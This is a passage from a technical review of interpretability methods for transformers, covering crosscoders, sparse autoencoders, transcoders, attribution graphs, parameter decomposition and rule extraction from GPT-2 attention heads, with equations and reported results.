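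The bag-of-heuristics account is incomplete. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, found that compact decision trees describe about 45% of the neurons in layer 5 well. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* reports mild evidence against the account, after testing and rejecting a theory of how the feed-forward layers compute which pieces change colour. OthelloGPT is also very large for its task, so it may have had room to learn many separate rules, whereas a more typical language model would have to share neurons between rules.

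The partial rules can also be wrong. One amounts to "if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are more likely to be the opponent's". It doesn't check who owns the pieces on B4 and C4. When the rule gives the wrong result, later layers usually correct the error, but the model takes longer to reach the correct board. A layer-by-layer method would extract the faulty rule accurately, but would also need all the later corrections to explain why the model's final answer is right.

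### Features that build up or persist

OthelloGPT's picture of the board takes shape over several layers. To look for similar behaviour in a language model, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, used a dictionary shared by all layers. A sparse autoencoder describes the activations of one layer as a sum of a few learned directions. A crosscoder gives each dictionary entry a single activation but a separate direction in every layer:

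$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W^{l}_{\text{enc}}\, a^{l} + b\Big), \qquad \hat a^{\,l} = W^{l}_{\text{dec}} f + b^{l}.$$

Here $a^l$ is the activation vector at layer $l$, and $\hat a^{\,l}$ is the crosscoder's reconstruction of it. The length of a feature's vector in $W^l_{\text{dec}}$ shows how strongly the feature is present at that layer.

In an 18-layer model, most features were strongest at one layer and weaker before and after it. The change was often gradual, and many features had a substantial presence in most or all layers. A feature's direction also changed considerably between layers, even those where the feature was strong, though its directions in different layers were still much more alike than chance would predict.

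When a feature persists across layers, the rule set grows with depth even where the network computes nothing new. In an example from Lindsey and colleagues, two features are present at five successive layers, and a third, computed from the first two, is present at the last three. Separate dictionaries for each layer would contain 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features in total, while an ideal crosscoder would contain three. Most of the rules extracted from the separate dictionaries would have the form "if the text is in French at layer 10, then it is in French at layer 11". Because a feature's direction drifts between layers, an extraction method can't identify these duplicates by direction alone and has to check whether the features are active on the same inputs.

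A feature that several layers build together is a harder case. If two feed-forward layers compute $F$ and $G$, and we leave out the attention between them, the stream becomes

$$x + F(x) + G\big(x + F(x)\big) \;\approx\; x + F(x) + G(x)$$

whenever $F(x)$ barely affects what the second layer reads. The two layers then act like one layer with the neurons of both, and a feature can be spread over neurons in each. Researchers call this cross-layer superposition. It is one reason why Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, studied the residual stream, which sums the layers' outputs, when they looked for features in Claude 3 Sonnet. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) uses the term in a slightly different sense, for a few features at different layers that are active together and jointly represent one concept. In that case, the predicate a person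 would want doesn't exist at any single layer.

Lindsey and colleagues warn that a feature's gradual growth across layers doesn't prove that the layers form it jointly. Suppose a feature has strength 0.5 after layer 5 and 1 after layer 6. Layer 6 may have computed its half independently, or it may have doubled what layer 5 wrote. A crosscoder would show the same strengths in both cases. Removing layer 5's contribution would distinguish the cases, leaving a strength of 0.5 in the first and zero in the second. The cases also need different rules. If the layers work independently, each needs a rule that raises the feature a little when the original conditions hold. If layer 6 only amplifies, its rule has one condition, that the feature is already present.

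Toy networks provide better evidence of joint computation. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, split a small network's weights into components and recovered functions that each spanned more than one layer. They knew the functions in advance, so they could check the result.

Crosscoders, like the related cross-layer transcoders, merge layers, so they can link a feature in layer 1 directly to one in layer 10. This makes the rules much shorter, but Lindsey and colleagues caution that the resulting causal description probably differs from what the model does. For example, several layers may be actively rewriting a feature that the description treats as simply persisting.

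### Parts that take over

Many of these experiments measure a part's importance by removing it (ablation) and seeing how much the output changes. This can understate the part's role, as with the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that seemed to have backups. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so might teach a network to cope with missing parts.

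For example, suppose a main part adds 1 to the score of the correct answer, and a backup adds 1 only if the main part hasn't:

| What is missing | Main part adds | Backup adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Main part | – | 1 | 1 |
| Backup | 1 | – | 1 |
| Both | – | – | 0 |

Testing the parts one at a time would suggest that neither matters. In normal use, the backup's condition, "the main part has not added the answer", is never true, so a method that learns rules from ordinary activations would miss the backup's rule. The remaining rules could still have perfect fidelity on ordinary inputs, but they would wrongly predict that disabling the main part removes the behaviour.

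In real models, compensation is usually partial. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for every attention head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text. The method compares a head's direct contribution to the output score with the drop in that score when the researchers replace the head's output with its output on another text. If a head's direct contribution falls by 2 but the total score falls by only 0.5, the rest of the network has made up 1.5. Many heads in later layers showed such repair, but ablating them still changed the output by a small but noticeable amount.

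A model can compensate for a removed component without having a dedicated backup. *The Hydra Effect* also found that late feed-forward layers tend to lower the score of the model's leading answer. Suppose two heads each add 2 to an answer's score, and a late layer then subtracts half the total, leaving 2. If one head is removed, the layer subtracts only 1, leaving 1, so the score falls by 1 even though the removed head contributed 2. The rescaling step before the output can have a similar effect, because removing a large contribution shortens the stream vector, and rescaling then enlarges what remains.

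Removing several parts together can reveal a backup, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The 144 attention heads of Pythia-160M form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Nikankin and colleagues avoided such a search by removing neurons whose partial rules applied to the same prompt, but this method requires already having a good idea of the rules.

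## Can learned decompositions supply the missing units?

A transformer's neurons, heads and layers come from its design, and training can spread one regularity over many of them. Several methods therefore try to learn new units from the trained network that each represent one condition or operation. The best known is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large dictionary. A latent may not match a feature the network uses, because the true features are unknown and so can't guide the SAE's training.

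### Dictionaries for activations

For an activation vector $x$, an SAE computes an activation $f_i$ for each latent and adds up the latents' directions to get a reconstruction $\hat x$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w^{\text{enc}}_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, w^{\text{dec}}_i.$$

Training adjusts both sets of directions to minimise

$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|w^{\text{dec}}_i\|.$$

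The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second penalises latent activations, so most latents stay at zero on any one input. The penalty includes the length of each direction because the SAE could otherwise keep it small by combining tiny activations with very long directions.

The code $h = f_1 - f_2$ from the toy models shows how this can undo superposition. One latent reads $h$ and writes +1, and another reads $-h$ and writes −1. Like the ReLU decoder, the two latents recover both features except when the features occur together.

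In 2024, Templeton and colleagues showed that the method works on a production model. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents were active on a typical token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in images as well as text, although the dictionary was trained only on text. However, about 65% of the largest dictionary's latents were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, compared with 2% of the smallest's.

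SAEs describe what a layer holds but not how the network computed it. To get from the latents before a feed-forward layer to those after it, one still has to go through the layer's polysemantic neurons. Transcoders avoid this by imitating the layer itself, a difference that *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also stresses. They predict the layer's output from its input:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) \approx b + \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(w^{\text{enc}}_i \cdot x + b_i)\, w^{\text{dec}}_i.$$

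This has the same form as the feed-forward layer, but it has more units and far fewer of them are active. Each latent is already close to a rule: if the stream extends far enough along $w^{\text{enc}}_i$, add a multiple of $w^{\text{dec}}_i$.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent reads from one layer but can write to that layer's output and to those of all later layers. If $a^{\ell'}$ lists the activations of the latents that read at layer $\ell'$, the predicted output of feed-forward layer $\ell$ is

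$$\hat y^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^{\ell'}, \qquad a^{\ell'} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W^{\ell'}_{\text{enc}}\, x^{\ell'}\big).$$

JumpReLU outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. A feature that persists across layers needs only one latent, as with a crosscoder. On one prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder.

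### Linking latents on one prompt

An attribution graph shows how the latents affect each other and the output on a single prompt. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues replace the feed-forward layers with the transcoder and freeze every attention pattern and rescaling factor at its value on that prompt. The only non-linear steps left are the latents' own thresholds. The effect of a source latent $s$ on a target latent $t$ is then

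$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear routes from its decoder directions to the target's encoder direction. Some routes stay at one position in the residual stream, and others pass through the output-value matrices of attention heads.

A latent's total input is the sum of the effects on it. Suppose a latent with a threshold of 2 gets 1.5 from "the first number ends in 6" and 0.9 from "the second number ends in 9". The total of 2.4 turns it on, but neither source would be enough alone, so on this prompt the latent computes the "and" of the two conditions.

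Ameisen and colleagues found latents of this kind when Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "36+59=". One path through the graph computes the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum, much like the partial rules Nikankin and colleagues found in neurons. Suppressing the latents for "ends in 6" changed the output from 95 to 98, as if the model had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, but the output was 91, so the graph is only approximately right.

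The intermediate latents for pairs of digits are there for a mathematical reason. The input to a latent that reads the two numbers $a$ and $b$ separately has the form $u(a) + v(b)$, and

$$[u(1)+v(4)] + [u(2)+v(3)] = [u(1)+v(3)] + [u(2)+v(4)].$$

If both brackets on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too. A latent active for both 1+4 and 2+3 must therefore be active for 1+3 or 2+4, so no latent can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. The same is true of a ReLU neuron. A rule set for addition needs a layer of rules about particular pairs before it can have a rule about the sum.

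Whole graphs are too large to read, because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues typically remove about 90% of the nodes, which reduces the explained share of behaviour by about 20%. In one of their examples, the default setting left 55 nodes. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) similarly keeps only the latents that carry 80% of the effect on the output score and the edges that carry 95%. After pruning, Ameisen and colleagues group related latents by hand, because none of the automatic groupings they tried worked well enough.

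The result holds for one prompt, whereas a rule should hold for many. Ameisen and colleagues also examined the fixed weights between latents, which don't depend on the prompt. Interference makes these weights hard to use, because two latents that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. For a latent that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections were to unrelated latents. Multiplying each weight by a measure of how often the two latents are active together gave more sensible connections. But if one latent reliably suppresses another, the two are rarely active together, so this correction tends to miss the "unless" part of a rule.

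### How much of a model the latents explain

A demanding test of a transcoder is to substitute it for the feed-forward layers and compare the model's predictions. In an 18-layer model, a transcoder with 10 million latents gave the same most likely next token as the original model on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Even so, 50% agreement would be poor for a set of extracted rules, and this test kept the original attention layers.

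Reconstruction was worse in the larger model. The normalised error was about 11.5% in the 18-layer model, with 88 latents active per token. In Claude 3.5 Haiku it was 21.7%, even with 30 million latents and 235 active per token.

Attribution graphs deal with this by adding the missing part of each layer's output back in as an error node. The graph then reproduces the model's activations exactly on that prompt, but an error node has no inputs and no readable meaning. Sometimes nearly everything of interest is in these nodes. When Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see latents related to refusal in the graph but couldn't trace where they came from.

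The best argument for the graphs is that they predict the results of experiments on the original model. When one latent was ablated, the effect on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. The predictions are reasonably good for the next few layers but much worse for later ones. The graphs are therefore a useful source of hypotheses, but a rule that spans many layers needs to be tested separately.

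A cross-layer transcoder can also reproduce a model's outputs accurately while misrepresenting how the model computes them. Suppose layer 1 computes B from A, and layer 2 computes C from B. A single latent that detects A can write B into the output of layer 1 and C into the output of layer 2. This needs one active latent instead of two, so the sparsity penalty favours it. The extracted rule is then "if A, then C", which gives the right answer on ordinary inputs but wrongly predicts that C will remain if someone removes B. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy network with known logic and gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in language models. ECLAIRE similarly skipped the steps between hidden layers, but its users knew which steps were missing.

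### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often replaces one general latent with several specific ones, an effect researchers call feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent active on all of them. They found none, and latents became less general as the dictionary grew. Someone who wanted the rule "if these conditions hold, then say 'during'" would instead get many narrow rules, and the number of rules would depend partly on the size of the dictionary.

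Absorption is a bigger problem for rule extraction because it adds exceptions. Suppose the network represents "Canadian city" and "Toronto" by two directions of length one at right angles, and a text about Toronto has both at strength 1. Two separate latents reconstruct it with a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions reconstructs it equally well with an activation, and therefore a penalty, of $\sqrt 2$, or about 1.41. The SAE therefore gets a lower penalty if its Toronto latent includes the "Canadian city" direction and its "Canadian city" latent stays off. The "Canadian city" latent then means "a Canadian city other than Toronto", although the network may have no such exception.

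*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* includes a benchmark of absorption based on simple concepts such as "starts with S", where zero is the best score. SAEs scored 0.087 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.097 in Llama 3.1 8B, a transcoder scored 0.025, and ordinary neurons scored almost exactly zero. The uncertainty on the SAE scores is larger than the scores, so these numbers are weak evidence about how common absorption is. A low score also doesn't prove that the units are good, since the neurons of an untrained network scored 0.007.

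Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They expect the solution to be a dictionary with several levels, in which "Toronto" and "Canadian city" can both be active. Matryoshka SAEs are an attempt at this.

### Different seeds and accumulated errors

If latents were simply the network's features, training a dictionary twice from different random starting points should give the same result. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on their model with 67 million weights. They matched each latent from one run with the most similar latent from the other and averaged the cosine similarities, which are 1 for identical directions and near 0 for unrelated ones.

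| Method | Trained to match each layer's output | Trained to match the model's final output |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder for each layer | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.61 | 0.35 |

A similarity of 0.81 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees. The average could combine exact matches with latents that have no counterpart, but in either case two people who used different seeds would write partly different rules for the same network.

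Errors also accumulate when several transcoders work together. Bushnaq and colleagues trained some of their transcoders on clean inputs, meaning the activations of the original model. When these replaced all four feed-forward layers and each still received clean inputs, the model's prediction loss of 2.71 rose by only 0.18 in the best case. When each transcoder instead worked from the output of those before it, the loss rose by between 2.9 and 3.5.

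Training the transcoders in sequence reduced the increase to 0.32 in the best case, but these transcoders raised the loss by 1.6 to 2.2 on clean inputs. They had evidently learned to correct each other's errors. Rules taken from such a transcoder would partly describe corrections to the rules for earlier layers, rather than anything the original network does. For these transcoders, accuracy on one layer at a time is a poor predictor of accuracy in combination.

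### Near-random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether the usual tests can distinguish a good dictionary from a bad one in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They first used artificial data with known features. Each 100-dimensional vector was a sum of about 20 features drawn from 3,200. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

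The type of SAE mattered even more when all features were equally common. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number, recovered three of them. So SAEs can find the true features, but a researcher might not be able to tell from reconstruction scores alone whether an SAE has found them.

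The researchers then trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In some, they restricted training so that each latent's output direction stayed close to its random starting direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The restricted SAEs scored nearly as well as the others:

| Test | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting activity from a written description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
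| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This result is striking but a little less damning than it looks, because the restricted latents could still have learned a good deal. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of up to 0.6 to some other direction that training moves it toward. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, that is a large overlap, since two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.02.

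SAEs whose output directions stayed completely fixed are a cleaner comparison. They did clearly worse than the fully trained SAE on two tests, explaining 58% of the variance and scoring 0.57–0.62 on changing facts. But they matched it at detecting concepts, where both scored 0.70 at one setting. Korznikov and colleagues point out that some of the tens of thousands of latents will correlate with almost any concept by chance. The SAEs with fixed directions could also still learn when each latent should be active, even though the effect of activating it was random.

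Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of SAEs. That seems right, but the criticism still matters for rule extraction. A latent with a clear description and a good detection score can serve as a predicate about the text, but the score doesn't show that the network uses the same predicate.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, offer a partial defence. They used the weights to find latents whose output directions favour a coherent group of tokens, such as "trust", "Trust" and "distrust". In Gemma 2, about a quarter of latents qualified. They ablated 100 of these latents in each of several layers of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and compared each with a latent from the same layer that had not qualified. In 88–100% of pairs, ablating the qualifying latent changed the score of its associated token more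 than ablating the comparison latent did. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for qualifying latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison latents.

The effects are large and show that these latents influence the output in the predicted way. However, Liu and Deng chose the latents because their directions point towards certain tokens, so a larger effect on those tokens is not very surprising. Repeating the experiment with Korznikov and colleagues' fixed random dictionaries would be more informative. The other three quarters of the latents may also have useful roles, but this method can't identify those roles.

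### Are neurons good enough?

The simplest alternative is to go back to neurons, which need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. The comparison in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* found them surprisingly competitive. In one test, a language model wrote a description of each unit and then used it to predict where the unit would be active. In another, one of the researchers looked at 50 units of each kind, without knowing which kind they were, and judged whether their strongest activations had a clear pattern. These are the results for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B:

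| Unit | Description score | Readable, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.78 | 15 |
| Transcoder latents | 0.79 | 27 |
| Neurons | 0.71 | 14 |
| Neurons, keeping only the ten strongest per token | 0.77 | 18 |
| Neurons in an untrained network | 0.68 | – |

The gap between 0.71 and 0.78 matters more than it seems to, because the untrained network scored 0.68, so ordinary neurons were only slightly more predictable than random ones. Keeping only the ten strongest neurons nearly closed the gap, but those neurons explained 16% of the variance in the layer's output, compared with 70% for the SAE. A rule extractor needs readable units that account for most of what the layer does, and the SAE is still well ahead by that standard.

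Ameisen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they set weak neuron activations to zero and compared the remaining neurons with two types of transcoder. Both types substantially outperformed the neurons in accuracy, sparsity and readability. But Arora and colleagues showed that a small set of neurons can reproduce a narrow behaviour as well as SAE latents can, so neurons may be the better choice for studying such behaviours.

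The human judgements are less encouraging for all the methods. Judges found no clear pattern in 35 of the 50 SAE latents. Transcoder latents did best, but many of the readable ones tracked only surface patterns, such as a particular word.

About 66% of the transcoder latents also had no close counterpart among the neurons, with a cosine similarity below 0.3 to every neuron's output pattern. These latents might be artifacts of the transcoder. But we would also expect low similarity to single neurons if the transcoder had correctly found features spread over several neurons, like "social security" in Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, so this measure can't distinguish the two explanations.

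### Splitting the weights instead

SAEs and transcoders build a new function that imitates the network. Parameter decomposition instead splits the network's own weights into simple components. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta.$$

Each component $u_c v_c^{\top}$ has rank one, so it reads a single direction $v_c$ and writes a single direction $u_c$. On an input $x$, it adds $(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c$ to the output. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate operations in superposition. The leftover matrix $\Delta$ makes the sum exact, and training keeps $\Delta$ small.

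A second network estimates how necessary each component is at each token, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. Training pushes these numbers down so that few components are necessary at a time. It also requires the model's output to stay almost the same when each component is scaled by any factor $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1. A component with $g_c = 1$ must therefore stay fully on, while one with $g_c = 0$ can be on, off or anywhere in between.

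Nobody can test every combination of factors, so Bushnaq and colleagues test some random combinations and some adversarial ones, for which an optimiser searches for the permitted combination that damages the output most.

Requiring the decomposition to work with any combination of unneeded components on or off discourages splitting. Suppose one component adds 1 to a "Canada" feature whenever the text mentions a Canadian city. A decomposition could replace it with two copies, one that counts as needed for Toronto and one for all other Canadian cities, while $\Delta$ subtracts the extra copy. This would pass if the method only had to work with every unneeded component off, since exactly 1 would still be added for each text. But the unneeded copy can also stay on while $\Delta$ is off. The total is then 2, which changes the output, so training penalises the split.

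A rank-one component can have more than one meaning. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some components did two unrelated jobs, depending on whether $v_c \cdot x$ was strongly positive or strongly negative. This is the same antipodal code, but in the weights. An extra penalty on frequently needed components encourages training to separate such jobs.

In the 67-million-weight model, the method found about 10,000 live components in 24 matrices, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token. Using only those components raised the prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The components therefore preserve much of the model's behaviour but lose much of the improvement from later training.

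The decomposition is also not very robust to the adversarial test. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, the KL divergence from the original predictions (zero when the predictions are identical) was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded components can therefore destroy the output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness may be too strict, since an adversary can exploit tiny interference that never matters in practice. They also think the method could do substantially better.

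### Components and transcoders compared

The clearest advantage of parameter decomposition is that the number of live components stays nearly constant as more are made available. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran it with half, one, two and four times the original number of available components, about 6,500 to 7,000 were live each time. (This count and the earlier figure of about 10,000 use different definitions of "live", so they aren't directly comparable.) The number of live transcoder latents, by contrast, grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

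They also compared directions across sizes. In a transcoder with 4,000 latents, 57.0% of the latents had more than one close match in a version with 32,000. For parameter components, the equivalent figure between the smallest and largest runs was 2.7%. This comparison is less convincing evidence than the steady count, because components from different runs rarely resemble each other closely enough to count as a match.

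Parameter components were no more accurate than transcoders when Bushnaq and colleagues trained both to preserve the model's final output. The best transcoders with 16 active latents raised the loss by 0.23 on clean inputs, compared with 0.42 for the components. In an earlier comparison, the components had damaged the model's predictions less than transcoders for a given number of active units. But those transcoders had been trained to copy individual layers, while the components had been trained to preserve the final output, which favoured the components.

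The components were much more consistent, however. Their loss rose by 0.32 to 0.42 whether the researchers replaced one layer or all four, and whether or not errors could pass from layer to layer. Transcoders trained for the final output got far worse when test conditions differed from training conditions. This consistency is probably worth more for composing rules across layers than a slightly lower loss under ideal conditions.

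Training with a different random seed can produce different components, even if their number stays the same. Across seeds, the average similarity was 0.52 for the directions that components read and 0.48 for those they write. It was 0.28 for whole components, which match only if both directions do. Transcoders trained on individual layers were more repeatable, at 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that many decompositions may be equally good, and that repeatability matters less than faithfulness.

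### What a rule needs from its units

A rule extractor needs to know when a unit is active and what it does next. It also needs the units to account for nearly all of the layer's computation, or the rules will leave out conditions that matter. None of the methods provides all of this:

| Unit | Has its own condition | Shows its effect on the computation | Covers the whole computation | Number stays stable as capacity grows |
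|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Yes, but often polysemantic | Yes | Feed-forward layers only | Fixed by the design |
| SAE latent | Yes | Not directly | No | No |
| Transcoder latent | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cross-layer transcoder latent | Yes | Yes, but may skip steps | No | No |
| Parameter component | No | Only the linear part | Nearly, including attention | Yes, in one small model |

The main obstacle to writing rules with parameter components is that a component has no threshold of its own to serve as a condition. The second network, itself a transformer that reads activations from every layer, predicts whether the model needs the component. "If the model needs component 12" is therefore a black-box prediction, and someone would still have to find a readable predicate that agrees with it. The "and" and "or" steps also happen outside the components, at the neurons that combine their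 outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues have only preliminary results on how components interact there.

Transcoder latents are the most practical starting point for rules about feed-forward layers, because each has a condition and an effect. A separate transcoder for each layer gives longer explanations than a cross-layer one but is less likely to skip a step. Parameter components are useful for attention because they can span heads, and one condition can involve several heads.

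## How well do rules written over sparse features fit?

Researchers can write rules about the latents of a sparse dictionary and check how often the rules are right. Two studies have done this in detail, one on attention heads in the language model GPT-2 small and one on a small transformer that plays the board game Othello. In both, the rules fit well in the first layer and worse in later ones.

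### From an attention head to a list of rules

*Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) uses one SAE for the residual stream that a head reads and another for the head's output. The goal is to predict from the input latents alone when an output latent is active.

The input dictionary describes the stream at position $i$ as a sum, $x_i \approx \sum_k f_k(x_i)\, d_k$, where $f_k$ is the activation of latent $k$ and $d_k$ is its direction. A head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so we can substitute this description into it. If an output latent reads the direction $u$, its activation at position $t$ is, leaving out biases and the dictionary's errors,

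$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i \le t} a_{ti} \sum_k f_k(x_i)\, V_k\Big), \qquad V_k = d_k^{\top} W_V^{\top} u.$$

The matrix $W_V$ turns a stream vector into the head's output. The value score $V_k$ is the amount by which latent $k$ raises the output latent when the head attends to a token where $k$ is active. The same substitution works for the attention weights:

$$a_{ti} \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{q,k} f_q(x_t)\, f_k(x_i)\, A_{qk}\Big), \qquad A_{qk} = d_q^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, d_k.$$

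Here $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the two factors of the query-key matrix. The attention score $A_{qk}$ measures how strongly latent $q$ on the current token directs attention to tokens where latent $k$ is active. Both scores can be computed from the weights and the dictionaries, without example text.

If both scores are high, the pair gives a **skip-gram rule**, which raises the output latent when $k$ is active on an earlier token and $q$ is active on the current one. One output latent in GPT-2's first layer is active on "then" in sentences such as "If that's his attitude, then". Among its input latents, the one for "If" has the highest value score (0.139), and the one for "then" has the highest attention score with it (0.132). This pair alone explains most of the examples. Another output latent is active in various texts about cars and needs a longer list of pairs joined by "or", including "vehicle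 … cruise" and "truck … seat".

An **absence rule** describes an input that turns the output latent down. One latent is active on "com" at the end of web addresses, through the pair "://" and "com", but not if "twitter" also appears. The scores show how this happens:

| Earlier token | Value score | Attention score with "com" |
|---|---|---|
| "://" | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| "twitter" | −0.007 | 0.097 |

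The value score of "twitter" is barely negative, so the token suppresses the latent mainly by drawing attention away from "://". For example, suppose the activations multiply both attention scores by 30, and ten other tokens have a score of zero. Without "twitter", the head gives "://" 52% of its attention, which contributes 0.062 to the output latent. With "twitter", the share falls to 27% and the total to 0.029. If the latent had a threshold of 0.05, "twitter" would switch it off. Someone who looked only at texts that activate the latent would see ordinary web addresses and have no reason to suspect the exception.

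A **counting rule** depends on how often something appears. In another first-layer head, one latent tends to be more active when "games" has appeared several times. A head can count by dividing its attention between the counted word and a fixed token, such as the first one in the text. If all these tokens have equal attention scores, one "games" gets 1/2 of the attention, two together get 2/3 and three get 3/4. A threshold of 0.7 then gives the rule "if 'games' has appeared at least three times". Heads can also compare two counts. If opening brackets have a value score of +1, closing brackets have −1 and all brackets get equal attention, the sum is positive exactly when more brackets have opened than closed. Friedman and colleagues found only a few counting rules in GPT-2.

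### Testing the rules on GPT-2

Friedman and colleagues trained a separate SAE with 2,048 latents on the output of each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. The input dictionary, which they took from earlier work, has 24,576 latents, which gives about 600 million possible pairs. To narrow these down, for each output latent they took the 100 input latents with the highest value scores, and for each of those the 100 latents with the highest attention scores. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs in two ways. One ranking multiplies the two scores. The other uses a small set of training texts to estimate how much the output latent would change if the pair's attention score changed slightly.

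The extracted rule set predicts that the output latent is active whenever the text matches at least one of the top pairs. Friedman and colleagues tested this on 100 output latents per head. For each, they collected the 100 texts that activated it most and 100 random texts that didn't activate it, and used half of each group for testing. (Their appendix gives 150 of each, split three ways, which leaves the same number for testing.)

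They scored the predictions with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of predicted activations that are real, and recall is the share of real activations that the rules predict:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

A rule that is never wrong when it applies but misses half of the activations has an F1 of 0.67.

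About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most output latents well. The ranking based on training texts needed fewer pairs to reach a given recall, but its precision was lower. In higher layers, the rules had lower F1 scores and needed more pairs.

The test is fairly easy, though. Suppose a rule set matches 95% of a latent's activations and wrongly matches 5% of other tokens. On a sample with equal numbers of active and inactive texts, its precision and F1 are both 0.95. But if the latent is active on only 1% of tokens in ordinary text, its precision there is about 0.16. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their test favours recall, because a random inactive text rarely resembles an active one.

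The test also rarely detects a missing absence rule. A text with both "://" and "twitter" is unlikely to be among a latent's strongest activations or to turn up in a small random sample. Leaving out the exception therefore barely lowers F1, much as the exception for Python code hardly affected the fidelity of the rule about Canadian cities.

To look for exceptions directly, Friedman and colleagues took the top pair for each output latent and searched for a distractor, an input latent that attracts more attention than the pair's own key and has a negative value score. Most output latents had a distractor. The share rose with depth, though the paper reports the first layer's share as "over a fourth" in one place and "over a third" in another. The criterion is loose because any of 24,576 latents can qualify, even with a value score just below zero.

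The effects on text are better evidence. Between 5 and 25% of texts that matched a skip-gram rule also contained its distractor, and the output latent was less active on these texts on average. In the first layer, Friedman and colleagues also added copies of a distractor word to the start of texts that matched the rule, and the activation fell further as they added more. Any extra word takes some attention, so part of the decline may not be specific to the distractor. But the "twitter" example shows that some exceptions are large enough to matter.

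### What the attention rules leave out

Each rule refers to one latent per token, but the attention score is a sum of contributions from every pair of active latents. In the "If … then" example, a latent for position could cancel the match when the two words are far apart, so the rule would need a condition about distance.

The search also assumes that the same latent both attracts a head's attention and determines what the head copies. This fails for a head that detects whether the previous word was an adjective, because position determines where the head attends and part of speech determines what it copies. A rule for this head needs both conditions on the earlier token, and a search that starts from high value scores can easily miss the one about position.

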